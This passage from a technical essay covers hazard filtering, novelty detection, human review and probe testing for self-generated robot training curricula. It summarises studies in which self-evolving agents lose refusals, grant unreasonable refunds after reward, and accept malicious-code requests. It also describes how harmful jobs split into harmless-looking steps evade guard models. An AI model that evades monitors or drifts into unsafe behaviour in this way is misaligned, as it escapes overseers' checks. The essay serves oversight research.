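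In a curriculum with a safety check, the stored tasks are the ones developers have checked, so the penalty steers the generator away from the examples they based their hazard list on. This makes the new tasks less like the ones people had in mind, but it doesn't make them dangerous.

Some novelty rewards have a weaker effect because they work inside a fixed map. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, sorted about 12,500 mathematics problems into 128 groups before training and never changed the groups. A new question's reward for suitable difficulty is multiplied by

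$$1+5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n},$$

where $n_c$ is a running count of recent questions in its group and $\bar n$ the average count across groups. The factor is 6 for an unvisited group and about 2.8 for one with an average count. The generator therefore has a strong reason to spread out across the map but no reason to leave it.

Every question goes to the nearest group, even if that group is far away, so a very unusual question looks like an ordinary member of it. A hazard classifier limited to a fixed list would hide unusual tasks in the same way, for example by filing the voice task under "private data".

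### New combinations fall between categories

A generator can also produce hazards outside the list by combining familiar skills. Suppose the robot learns when the resident usually sleeps, so that it can vacuum at other times, and learns to open the front door for couriers. A later task is to accept deliveries quietly during the resident's nap. The robot may now let strangers in while nobody is watching. A reviewer could check this task against "private data", "physical harm" and "forcing locks" without finding a match, because no data leaves the flat, the robot doesn't touch anyone, and it opens the door normally.

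These categories describe particular acts. A category based on an outcome, such as "a stranger enters without the resident's knowledge", would cover the combination, but outcomes are harder to check in a task's code than acts and objects.

### Rejecting listed hazards leaves the unlisted ones

A filter can change the mix of hazards even if the generator never changes. In the following invented example, a generator makes 50 hazardous proposals, and the filter is much better at recognising hazards on the list than hazards missing from it.

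| Hazardous tasks | Listed | Unlisted | Unlisted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Rejected | 38 | 1 | 3% |
| Accepted | 2 | 9 | 82% |

The filter is worth having because it reduces the number of hazardous tasks from 50 to 11. But 9 of those 11 involve hazards missing from the list, compared with 10 of the original 50. An auditor who checked the accepted tasks against the same list would find at most two hazardous ones and might conclude that the curriculum was almost free of hazards.

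Improving the filter only on listed hazards increases the share of missed hazardous tasks whose hazards are unlisted. If the filter caught all 40 tasks with listed hazards, only the nine with unlisted hazards would get through. That would be an improvement, but further work on the listed categories could not reduce the total further.

The archive can then carry the change into the next round. Suppose each accepted hazard leads to one similar proposal, and the filter catches the same proportions as before. On average, 0.1 listed and 8.1 unlisted hazards would get through, so the listed hazards would have nearly disappeared while the number of unlisted ones would have hardly declined.

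Developers can distinguish this effect from a change in the generator by having people label samples of proposed and accepted tasks. If the unlisted share is higher among accepted tasks than among proposals from the same round, the filter is causing the difference. If the share rises among proposals from one round to the next, the generator's output is changing too.

### Generators that repeat themselves

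Measurements often show limited novelty in the tasks that language models generate. Much of this evidence comes from R-Zero, a training loop in which one model writes mathematics questions and another learns to answer them. The first model receives the most reward when the solver's repeated answers to a question agree about half the time, and it loses reward when questions in the same batch have similar wording.

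Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of its three closest predecessors. Over five rounds of R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, even though the penalty for repetition fell. The generator had learned to vary the wording of questions that required the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can require the same calculation as one about cars and wheels.

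*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the collapse happened between the first and second rounds. Two common measures of surface variety stayed flat throughout, so they did not reveal it. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the questions from an 8-billion-parameter generator were in the useful range of difficulty.

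The problem may be at least as serious outside mathematics. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that, when no program can check the answers, generators favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare patterns such as subtle metaphors. A household generator with this tendency might propose hundreds of versions of "put the cup on the table" and never propose anything like the voice task.

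Systems with a fixed space of tasks can also stop producing novelty. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month. They expect POET's novelty to level off once its agents can solve every terrain its settings allow. They also argue that language models trained on fixed data are not open-ended for an observer who can model that data.

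These results are a good reason to doubt that every generator will keep producing tasks outside its hazard list, but they don't make a fixed list sufficient. Even with 84% duplicates, a generator that proposed 8,000 tasks per round would produce 1,280 that weren't. Repetition can also do harm if the repeated task teaches an unlisted skill, because the learner gets plenty of practice at it.

Developers also have a strong reason to stop the repetition, since it limits what the learner gains. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter R-Zero model fell from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five, close to its starting score. R-Diverse, which compares the reasoning behind questions and keeps a record of earlier rounds, reached 52.6, and its share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%.

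Dineen and colleagues used a simpler remedy. For each batch, they blocked a random 15% or 25% of the words and word fragments that the generator could use. Blocking 25% raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average score from 39.4 to 43.8 but lowered the 4-billion-parameter solver's score from 38.3 to 36.5. Blocking 15% raised the smaller solver's score to 39.3. Keeping a generator varied therefore takes some tuning, but good tuning produces a better solver. The objection from repetition will weaken as these methods spread.

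Hughes and colleagues also suggest that a language model might go beyond its training data by recombining ideas in its context, with some outside measure of whether the results are valid. A curriculum with an archive and a simulator has both ideas to recombine and a way to check the results.

The duplicate counts provide little direct evidence about hazards, because every question in these experiments was about mathematics. A question can be new and still belong to an old category. The puzzles about chickens and cars suggest that a hazard category based on the skill would cover many tasks that look different. The evidence is therefore compatible with slow or no drift in a generator that repeats itself, and with faster drift in one that developers have pushed to explore.

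### Staying near known safe behaviour

Sheth and colleagues suggest several ways to limit exploration, as directions for research rather than tested solutions. One is to allow only behaviour close to what developers already know to be safe. For a set of safe tasks $S$ and a measure of distance $d$, the generator could propose a task $\tau$ only if

$$\min_{s\in S} d(\tau,s)\le\delta .$$

This opposes the push away from the archive. If $S$ never grows, the generator has to stay in a small region and can't use distant stepping stones, such as the stumps that POET's walker learned to stand up on.

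If newly accepted tasks join $S$, the limit applies to each step but not to the total distance. With $\delta=0.1$, a chain of 30 accepted tasks could end a distance of 3 from where it began. POET's obstacle courses became very difficult in this way. Hughes and colleagues note that each course differed only slightly from its parent. Developers could prevent this drift by measuring distance from the original safe tasks, or by admitting a task to $S$ only after testing the skill it taught.

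The rule can also conflict with a novelty penalty. R-Diverse penalises a question when its similarity to the closest stored question exceeds 0.5. If a safety rule required a similarity of at least 0.6 to a stored safe task, every permitted task would be penalised. If the rule required 0.4, only tasks with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.5 would be permitted without a penalty.

Closeness is also only a proxy for safety. A jammed cupboard is close to a child-locked one by almost any measure, and a cold pan is close to a hot one, but the risks differ. The rule works best where developers can describe dangerous conditions precisely, for example as the speed of a robot arm near a person. For less formal settings, Sheth and colleagues suggest using language models to judge novelty and risk, but these models can also fail to recognise hazards.

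### Budgets for novelty and complexity

A budget limits how much new tasks may differ from earlier ones, or how complicated they may become. Its main benefit is giving people time to keep up. If reviewers can examine 100 unusual tasks a week and the generator produces 400, a budget of 100 lets them see every one before training, but the unusual part of the curriculum then advances at a quarter of its previous speed.

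The budget slows drift but doesn't stop it, since 100 unusual tasks a week still add up to 5,200 in a year. It also rules out large jumps, including useful ones. Sheth and colleagues describe speed, novelty and safety as a trade-off in which improving two always worsens the third. They don't prove this, and a less laborious or more accurate way to review tasks could improve safety at the same speed. But the trade-off does exist when the number of reviewers is fixed.

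A novelty budget also needs to measure how new the skill is. If it counts new wording instead, harmless variations can use it up, while a new skill described in familiar words uses almost none of it. R-Diverse comes closer to measuring the skill by translating each question into a short program and comparing the programs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work in areas that are hard to express as code, which probably include many household tasks involving people.

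Another weakness of complexity budgets is that dangerous tasks can be very simple. "Lock the bedroom door from the outside" would fit within almost any limit. Keeping tasks simple helps a reviewer understand them, but somebody still has to notice the danger.

### Broad principles in place of lists

Developers could also replace the list with a principle, such as "reject any task that would teach the robot to harm or deceive a person". This covers the voice task and the quiet delivery without naming either. But judges will apply a principle less consistently than a list, and a cautious judge will reject many useful tasks.

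Suppose the 50 hazardous proposals are part of a batch of 1,000, and the list wrongly rejects 2% of the 950 harmless tasks. Suppose also that a language model applying the principle catches only 30 of the 40 listed hazards but 6 of the 10 unlisted ones, and wrongly rejects 10% of the harmless tasks. The last row shows the average result of rejecting any task that fails either check, assuming the two checks make mistakes independently.

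| Check | Listed hazards accepted | Unlisted hazards accepted | Harmless tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| Principle | 10 | 4 | 95 |
| Both | 0.5 | 3.6 | 112 |

With these invented numbers, replacing the list with the principle would be a mistake, because the number of accepted hazards would rise from 11 to 14. Using both would reduce it to about four, but would also reject 93 more harmless tasks. The benefit would be smaller if both checks missed the same hazards, which is likely when one language model applies them both.

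Sheth and colleagues likewise expect general rules to prevent some kinds of failure but not all. These rules are easier to apply when they describe outcomes. For the household robot, a judge could ask whether a skill could help someone enter the flat, take the resident's money or injure the resident without the resident's agreement. The voice task and the quiet delivery would both raise concern, but the answer would depend on who can give the robot orders and who is at the door. The judge must therefore be able to answer "cannot tell", and the developers need someone to decide those cases.

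## Finding tasks that fit no category and sending them to people

Letting a judge answer "cannot tell" helps only if it gives that answer for the right tasks and people have time to review those tasks. A task outside the taxonomy can be harmless, like folding napkins, or dangerous, like imitating the resident's voice, so the lack of a matching category doesn't show whether a task is dangerous. A detector that flagged every task without a matching hazard would flag almost the whole curriculum.

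Developers therefore also need labels for ordinary tasks, such as tidying, carrying and watering plants, with examples that people have checked. The detector can then flag tasks that match neither a listed hazard nor a known harmless category. Most evidence on such detectors comes from exam questions and chat traffic, so it may not hold for generated training tasks.

### An explicit "none of these"

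The easiest method is to give a language model the task, the list of categories and the option "none of these". This relies on the model being able to distinguish a category that fits the task from one that is only the closest match.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) tested a similar ability using ten-option mathematics questions with the correct answer removed. The prompt told models to abstain if no option was valid, and they lost a point for a wrong choice but none for abstaining. Nine models still chose a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. The rates were almost as high (8.6% to 45.5%) on questions that each model had consistently solved when the correct answer was included, so ignorance doesn't explain the errors. On a smaller set covering many subjects, the two models tested chose a wrong option in 40.3% and 46.5% of cases.

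Instructing the model to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty. On questions it had previously solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt described only the scoring, and 9.1% when the prompt also included the instruction to abstain if no option was valid. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made little difference.

Models also make the opposite mistake. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), adding "none of the above" to questions that had a correct answer lowered one model's accuracy on bird photographs from 61.4% to 55.7%. Abstention was almost perfect only when the wrong options came from unrelated subjects. Generated tasks are rarely that easy, because a listed category usually comes close, as "private data" does for the voice task.

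*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the prompt can also cause a model to answer "unknown". One of the paper's prompts asks a model that gave this answer whether the question was too hard for it or unanswerable. Developers could ask a hazard classifier a similar question. If the classifier can't understand a task, the task needs a clearer description. If it understands the task but can't place it, the task may need a new category.

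Developers can test the classifier by temporarily removing a category. If they take "locks" off the list and the classifier files half of the known lock tasks under "physical harm", it will probably also misfile hazards that nobody has listed.

### Distance from labelled examples

Another method converts each task into an embedding and measures its distance from those of the labelled examples. It assumes that a task teaching an unfamiliar skill will also have an unfamiliar description.

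Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system at the security company Sangfor that uses this method. It updates a guardrail, a small model that screens the requests and answers of a larger one. The novelty score of an input $x$ is

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x'\in \text{NN}_k(x)}\big(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\big),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the embedding and the sum covers the $k=10$ nearest training examples. With only three neighbours, at similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the score would be 0.3. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores that the training examples receive when the system compares each with the rest. About 1% of familiar inputs will therefore exceed it, so a generator producing 100,000 tasks a day would trigger about 1,000 flags before it proposed anything new. The system groups the flagged inputs and passes a group to people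 once it has at least 30 members. They decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

Ming and colleagues chose distance in meaning because new harms can look ordinary. They compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which adapts when an input looks anomalous. Its detector did not flag two of three new harm categories, both of which were misinformation in plain language. Even so, Ming and colleagues say that such gaps came to light mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling. A curriculum has no customers to report gaps, so its developers would depend more on the detector.

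A task can be unsafe even if its embedding is close to that of a safe task. For example, "lock the bedroom door from the outside" is close to "close the bedroom door". Harmless tasks can also be far from every known task, especially when the generator is rewarded for novelty. Embedding a short prediction of the skill that the task's reward would teach, as well as the task's text, might reduce these errors.

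### Disagreement among several judges

Developers can also have several models classify the same task, then flag the task if the labels differ. This helps only if the models make different mistakes.

*From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes a method in which several models debate a question and then state probabilities for the answers. The method averages these probabilities and keeps a set of plausible answers. Across eight exam subjects, when the models had agreed on a wrong answer, the set contained more than one answer 81.9% of the time. The probabilities thus often showed uncertainty that a simple vote would not have shown. But in subjects such as law, the method sent most questions to people.

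Averaging the judges' answers hides whether they disagreed or were undecided. Suppose one judge gives the voice task a 90% chance of being "private data" and a 10% chance of being harmless, and another gives the reverse. The average is 50% for each category, the same as for two undecided judges. Confident judges who disagree may be interpreting a category differently, while undecided judges may need more information about the task. Developers should therefore keep the individual answers.

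Related models may also miss the same dangers and so not disagree. *AgentHazard* (2026) splits harmful jobs for computer-use agents into steps that look harmless. Three sizes of the guard model Qwen3Guard flagged between 15.3% and 16.6% of the complete sequences, which suggests that they were limited by their training data rather than their size. Models from different developers are therefore likely to help more than larger versions of the same model.

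### Calibrated abstention

A model that states 95% confidence may be right much less often. **Conformal prediction** corrects for this by comparing each new case with labelled ones. For every candidate label $y$, it calculates how badly the new task fits that label, $S_{n+1}^{(y)}$, and compares this with the scores of $n$ labelled tasks:

$$p(y)=\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\big[S_i^{(y)}\ge S_{n+1}^{(y)}\big]}{n+1}.$$

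Suppose 29 of 999 labelled tasks fit their own labels at least as badly as the voice task fits "private data". Then $p=30/1000=0.03$. The method keeps every label with $p(y)>\alpha$, so with $\alpha=0.05$ it drops "private data". If the method's assumptions hold, the set of labels it keeps contains the correct label at least 95% of the time.

Developers can then decide which sets to send to people. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) lets the model give a single answer, give a set of plausible answers or abstain. In *Prune 'n Predict* (2025), a person decides when a set exceeds a maximum size. Raising that maximum reduces the number of reviews but lowers the accuracy of the answers left to the model.

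The usual guarantee assumes that the correct label is on the list. If it isn't, a set with one familiar label can look certain but be wrong. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove that coverage (the share of cases in which the set contains the correct label) can't exceed one minus the probability of a new label. If half of new cases have new labels, coverage is at most 50%, even with a target of 90%.

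They add a "joker", a placeholder for every unseen label, and decide when to include it by building on the Good–Turing estimate. This estimates the chance that the next example has a new label as the share of examples so far whose label has occurred only once. If people label 2,000 random tasks by skill and 30 labels occur once, the estimated chance that the next task has a new label is 1.5%.

The decision for a particular task also depends on how familiar it looks. The test counts how many of the 30 one-off tasks look at least as familiar as the new one, adds one and divides by 2,001. With a tolerance of 0.01, a count of 24 gives 0.0125 and the joker stays in the set, while a count of 4 gives 0.0025 and the joker drops out.

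With a tolerance of 5%, the method would leave the joker out of every set in this example, because new labels are rarer than that. The guarantee holds on average across tasks, so it offers little protection against rare dangers. If 100 of 100,000 tasks involve unlisted hazards, misclassifying all of them would lower coverage by only 0.1 percentage points.

Coverage also differs from the error rate among tasks that no person reviews. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to control that error rate. Suppose the label sets for 1,000 tasks have 95% coverage, so 50 sets omit the correct label. If 600 tasks receive a single label and skip review, and all 50 errors are among them, 8.3% of the unreviewed tasks have the wrong label.

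Finally, the guarantee requires **exchangeability**, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information. An automatic curriculum violates this because later tasks build on earlier skills. Recalibrating each week on a fresh random sample reduces the problem but doesn't restore the guarantee.

### Clustering and Clio

Clustering looks for patterns across many tasks instead of judging them one at a time. The largest published example is Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, built at Anthropic to study how people use its Claude models. Clio works in several steps:

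1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done.
2. Clio turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can search, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones.

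Clio recovered the correct category 94% of the time on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so clustering a day's generated tasks at a similar cost would be cheap.

Anthropic also used Clio to find gaps in its safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation was, and analysts looked for groups of conversations with high ratings but few classifier flags. They found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged other groups too often, such as requests for help with job applications. This comparison can't reveal a danger that both the rating model and the classifiers miss.

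Groups can reveal dangers that no single item contains. In one case, many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated scheme. In a curriculum, a similar warning could be a growing group of tasks about the resident's sleeping hours alongside another about opening the front door. Developers should group tasks by what a robot that succeeds at them would be able to do, since grouping by topic would put "open the jammed cupboard" with furniture.

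Clustering relies on a new hazard appearing in many similar tasks. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is no use for finding a single extreme case and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. K-means can also group a lone voice task with ordinary phone calls and so hide it, much as Mishra's fixed groups would.

Categories built from examples also miss different harms than an expert's list does. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derived a list of AI harms from social media posts and compared it with a list by experts. The list from posts included specific harms missing from the expert list, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, but it lacked abstract harms such as the concentration of power. Developers will therefore probably need both approaches.

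### The review budget

Suppose a generator proposes 100,000 tasks a day, of which 100 need human attention. A detector with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 99,900 tasks, it adds 4,995 false alarms. People would then have to review 5,085 tasks a day, fewer than 2% of which need their attention. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 170 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight hours without a break.

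The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the flags to matter. There is no evidence that current detectors come close to that rate on generated tasks, so developers have to use their reviews more selectively. The table compares some options, using invented figures for how well each works.

| Option | Reviews per day | Tasks needing attention that reach a reviewer | Share of reviews that matter |
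|---|---|---|---|
| Review every flag | 5,085 | 90 of 100 | 1.8% |
| Review 500 flags at random | 500 | 9 of 100 | 1.8% |
| Review the 500 highest-ranked flags | 500 | 54 of 100 | 11% |
| Sample two flags from each of 250 clusters, then finish the suspicious clusters | About 600 | About 72 of 100 | 12% |
| Run a second automatic check, then review what remains | 331 | 81 of 100 | 24% |
| Slow the generator to 20,000 tasks and review 500 flags at random | 500 | 9 of 20 | 1.8% |

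**Ranking** puts the most worrying flags first, for example by combining novelty, disagreement and the harm a mistake could cause. The table assumes that 60% of the true flags reach the top 500. If a ranking model gives an unfamiliar danger a low score, tasks with that danger will stay at the bottom every day.

**Sampling by cluster** works well when dangerous tasks resemble one another. For the table, we assume that 72 of the 90 true flags fall into six clusters, each with 12 dangerous tasks out of 15. A reviewer who samples two tasks from one of these clusters has a 97% chance of finding at least one dangerous task, and can then read the rest of the cluster. The other 18 true flags are scattered, so the samples catch only about two of them.

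**A second check** follows the layered oversight that Sheth and colleagues propose, in which monitors that need little compute screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. For the table, we assume that the second check also has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's.

Slowing the generator lets people review about half of the flags instead of a tenth, though it doesn't make individual reviews more productive. The number of tasks that need attention but don't get reviewed falls from 91 a day to 11. The learner also gets fewer tasks, but the loss may be small if many of the removed tasks would have been near-duplicates.

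Developers also need a default for flagged tasks that nobody has reviewed. Excluding them from training is safer, but it removes the most unusual tasks first, including useful stepping stones, so people should still review some of them.

### Auditing tasks that nobody flagged

Reviewing the flagged tasks shows how many flags were correct, but not how many dangerous tasks the detector missed. To estimate recall, people also have to read a random sample of the 94,915 unflagged tasks. In this example, ten of the unflagged tasks need attention, or about 1 in 9,500.

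A small sample can't show that the detector misses few tasks. If people read 1,000 unflagged tasks and find nothing, the true rate of missed tasks could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That would mean 285 missed tasks a day and a recall of 24%. If they read 1,000 a day for 30 days, they should find about three. If they find exactly three, the estimated recall is about 90%, with a plausible range from 76% to 98%. This assumes the detector and the mix of tasks stay the same over the 30 days.

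Developers can improve the estimate by sampling some groups more heavily. For example, people could read 500 of the 5,000 unflagged tasks closest to the threshold and 500 of the remaining 89,915. Each dangerous task found in the first group then counts as 10 in the estimate, and each one in the second as about 180. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) used a similar approach to check its labels, adding prompts from rare harm categories until each had at least 30. Sampling by category helps only with categories that already have names, so developers must still draw some of the sample from all unflagged tasks.

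Such an audit would look wasteful if its only purpose were to catch dangerous tasks. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even points for human review that include its cost and the reviewer's error rate. In a simplified version, a review pays for itself when the probability $p$ that the task is dangerous satisfies

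$$p>\frac{C}{(1-\varepsilon)L},$$

where $C$ is the cost of a review, $\varepsilon$ the chance that the reviewer misses the danger and $L$ the loss from training on the task. With $C=\$2$, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $L=\$1{,}000$, the break-even point is 0.25%. The average flag, at 1.8%, easily passes, while a random unflagged task, at about 0.01%, does not. The audit is worthwhile because it shows developers whether they can trust the detector.

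Developers can also plant known dangerous tasks among the unflagged ones to measure recall for those kinds of task with far fewer reviews. This can't replace the random sample, because the planted tasks cover only dangers someone has already thought of.

### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer who sees only a task's description may miss the danger. In *AgentHazard*, no guard model flagged more than 5% of harmful jobs from the first step alone, and the best model flagged 27% after reading every step. People may do better, but they also need the context. A form for the voice task might look like this.

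| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer the phone in the resident's voice and confirm a dentist's appointment; code attached |
| Reward | 10 points if the caller believes that the resident is speaking |
| Parent tasks | Repeat a sentence at the same pitch; take a telephone message |
| Expected skill | Imitating a familiar person well enough to convince a listener |
| Nearest labelled tasks | Read the resident's diary aloud (private data); take a telephone message (harmless) |
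| Reason for review | One judge answered "none of these"; high novelty score |

The description alone suggests a helpful phone call, but the reward shows that the robot earns points for deceiving the caller. The parent tasks matter most for combinations such as the quiet delivery during the resident's nap. The expected skill is a model's prediction, so the reviewer should be able to correct it. It makes sense to hide the last field until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion, because a reason for suspicion could influence that opinion. Hiding it also lets developers mix in tasks from the random audit without revealing which ones they are.

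The reviewer then chooses one of four outcomes:

- **Allow** sends the task to training and adds it to the labelled harmless examples.
- **Reject** applies when the task teaches a listed hazard that the classifier missed. The reviewer records which one.
- **Hold** keeps the task out of training and the archive until someone answers a specific question, such as whether the robot can imitate a voice at all. It needs a deadline, or the queue will grow indefinitely.
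- **Add a category** applies when the task is dangerous and no existing category covers it. The task stays out of training while someone writes the category.

To add a category at Sangfor, people describe the new harm, state where its boundary lies and supply at least 30 examples. The gambling category, for example, covers text that helps someone gamble but not text that only mentions gambling. The system then writes harmless examples on the same topic, so that the guardrail learns to tell harmful purposes from harmless ones. For voice imitation, a harmless example might describe a robot reading a bedtime story in a cartoon character's voice.

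Developers shouldn't wait for 30 examples before acting on a serious danger. One clear voice task is enough reason to block similar ones temporarily. The generator can then write variations for people to label, as long as none enter training or the archive. Tasks accepted before the category existed will also need new labels.

### Fatigue and disagreement

People who review every flag will find only one task that matters in every 57, or about one every two hours if each takes two minutes. Someone who has allowed fifty tasks in a row may well allow the next without reading it properly. Tamkin and colleagues list repetitive work and distressing material among the reasons to limit human review of conversations. Reviewers of Anthropic's training environments dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which suggests that the same can happen with generated tasks.

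Reviewers' mistakes reduce the recall of the whole process. If the detector catches 90% of the tasks that matter and people recognise 80% of those, the combined recall is 72%. Developers can use planted tasks to check whether reviewers' attention falls during a shift, and can respond with shorter shifts or fewer tasks per person. Grouping similar tasks saves reading time, but a mistake on the first may carry over to the rest.

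Using two reviewers also catches more dangerous tasks. Suppose each recognises 80% of dangerous tasks and wrongly objects to 10% of harmless ones. If one objection is enough to hold a task, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the pair catches 96% of the dangerous tasks but also holds 19% of the harmless ones. A second reviewer doubles the work for each decision, so developers might use two only for highly ranked flags and a share of the random audit.

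When two reviewers disagree about what the robot would learn, testing the trained robot can settle the question, as long as it is trained in isolation and nobody reuses the policy. If they disagree only about whether the skill is acceptable, the developers have to set a limit, as with the hot pan. Repeated disagreements in one cluster may mean the list lacks a category for those tasks, so developers should examine them together before settling them one by one.

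## Measuring what the learner acquired with probe environments

Even if reviewers approve every task in a curriculum, the robot may learn to open child locks by practicing on jammed cupboards, or stop knocking before it enters the bedroom. To find such changes, developers need **probe environments**, which they keep out of training and use to test what the learner can now do.

### Models that became less safe on harmless tasks

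In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow. They call this process "misevolution" when it leads to harmful results that nobody intended.

The test of weight changes used four models from Absolute Zero, the loop in which one model writes coding puzzles and solves them. Each was compared with the Qwen2.5 model it started from, using four sets of harmful requests. One set, RedCode-Gen, contains requests for malicious code, and the other three cover many kinds of harm.

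| Starting model | HarmBench, safe answers | HEx-PHI, safe answers | SALAD-Bench, safe answers | RedCode-Gen, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| 14B Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| 7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

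Every score fell. Some drops are small enough to be due to chance, such as the first one on HarmBench, which is 18 of 400 requests. The drops on SALAD-Bench, which has about 21,000 requests, are much too large to be due to chance.

To see when the decline happened, the researchers repeated the self-training on the two 7B models for 200 steps and measured safety on HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety trended downward throughout, so they concluded that the damage builds up gradually.

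They also tested SEAgent, the computer-use agent discussed earlier whose unsafe completions rose overall, on 140 of the 492 tasks in the RiOSWorld benchmark. Before training on its self-generated curriculum, the agent explicitly refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it started work on a request to insert a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers. Its unsafe rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on CAPTCHA tasks. Judging by the percentages, the number of scored tasks in these categories seems to have differed before and after training, so the results for single categories are rough.

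A separate experiment changed only the agent's memory, not its weights. A coding agent called SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through 50 ordinary software problems in three rounds and wrote down strategies. Once its prompt included these notes, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

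The second prompt differed in its notes and also told the agent to learn from its past successes. The wording of that instruction matters, since refusals rose to 66.9% when the researchers told the agent to treat its memories only as references. Testing the instruction to learn from past successes with unrelated notes would have shown how much of the drop came from the notes.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, Shao and colleagues tested an agent on ten queries after every ten rounds of conversation. The agent stayed safe for most of the run, but its safety collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with success. A developer who tested only at the start and at round 50 would have missed this change.

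Even rearranging the steps of a workflow reduced refusals. After an optimiser tuned a workflow for coding performance, its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow only produced three answers and chose one, but it tended to choose the most detailed, which was often the most harmful.

### Why fewer refusals don't prove a new skill

These experiments mostly measured propensity, not capability. Qwen3-Coder's weights were the same before and after it gained its notes, so the experiment shows that the model used whatever ability it had more often, not that it learned to write malware.

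The Absolute Zero results are harder to interpret. HarmBench counts an answer as safe if a classifier doesn't judge it harmful, so a muddled answer from a weak model can count as safe. Self-training improved these models' reasoning, which could have turned some muddled answers into usable harmful ones. Part of the decline in safe answers may therefore come from a gain in capability, and HarmBench doesn't measure how much.

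The conclusion is further limited because the starting models were Base and Coder versions of Qwen2.5, not the Instruct versions that developers train to act as assistants. The Coder models refused less than a third of malware requests even at the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about how fast a well-trained assistant would lose its refusals. Shao and colleagues also had no comparison group trained equally long on puzzles written by people, so the cause could be reinforcement learning on code in general, whoever writes the puzzles.

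The problem doesn't seem to be limited to base models. SEAgent started from a model that had already been through preference training, and AgentGen, which trains on generated planning tasks, started from an Instruct version of Llama 3.1, but both became less safe. A short round of safety training raised the 7B Base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still five requests below its original score.

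Refusal tests are worth running at every checkpoint because they take few resources and show when a learner has lost safety habits. To find out whether it has gained a dangerous skill, developers need a test in which the learner is trying to succeed.

### A probe for child locks

The first step is to define the skill precisely enough to score it. For the household robot, the skill could be "opens a latch designed to keep children out, without a key or instructions, within two minutes". Testers would disagree about what counts as "defeats safety equipment", and "opens the red lock" would cover only one object.

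Developers then build environments that the robot has never trained in. They should vary features that don't affect how a lock works, such as its colour, its height and what the cupboard contains. Varying the mechanism as well shows how far the skill extends. Four mechanisms with three appearances each make 12 locks, and testing each lock from five starting positions takes 60 runs. Each scene should also have an unlocked version. If the robot can't open the unlocked cupboard, it may have failed to reach the handle, so its failure on the locked version doesn't show whether it can open the lock.

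The robot takes the test before training and again at regular checkpoints, with learning switched off so that the test doesn't become practice. A control robot trains for equally long on tasks without latches or handles and takes the same tests. The gain from the curriculum is then

$$G=(S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}})_{\text{curriculum}}-(S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}})_{\text{control}},$$

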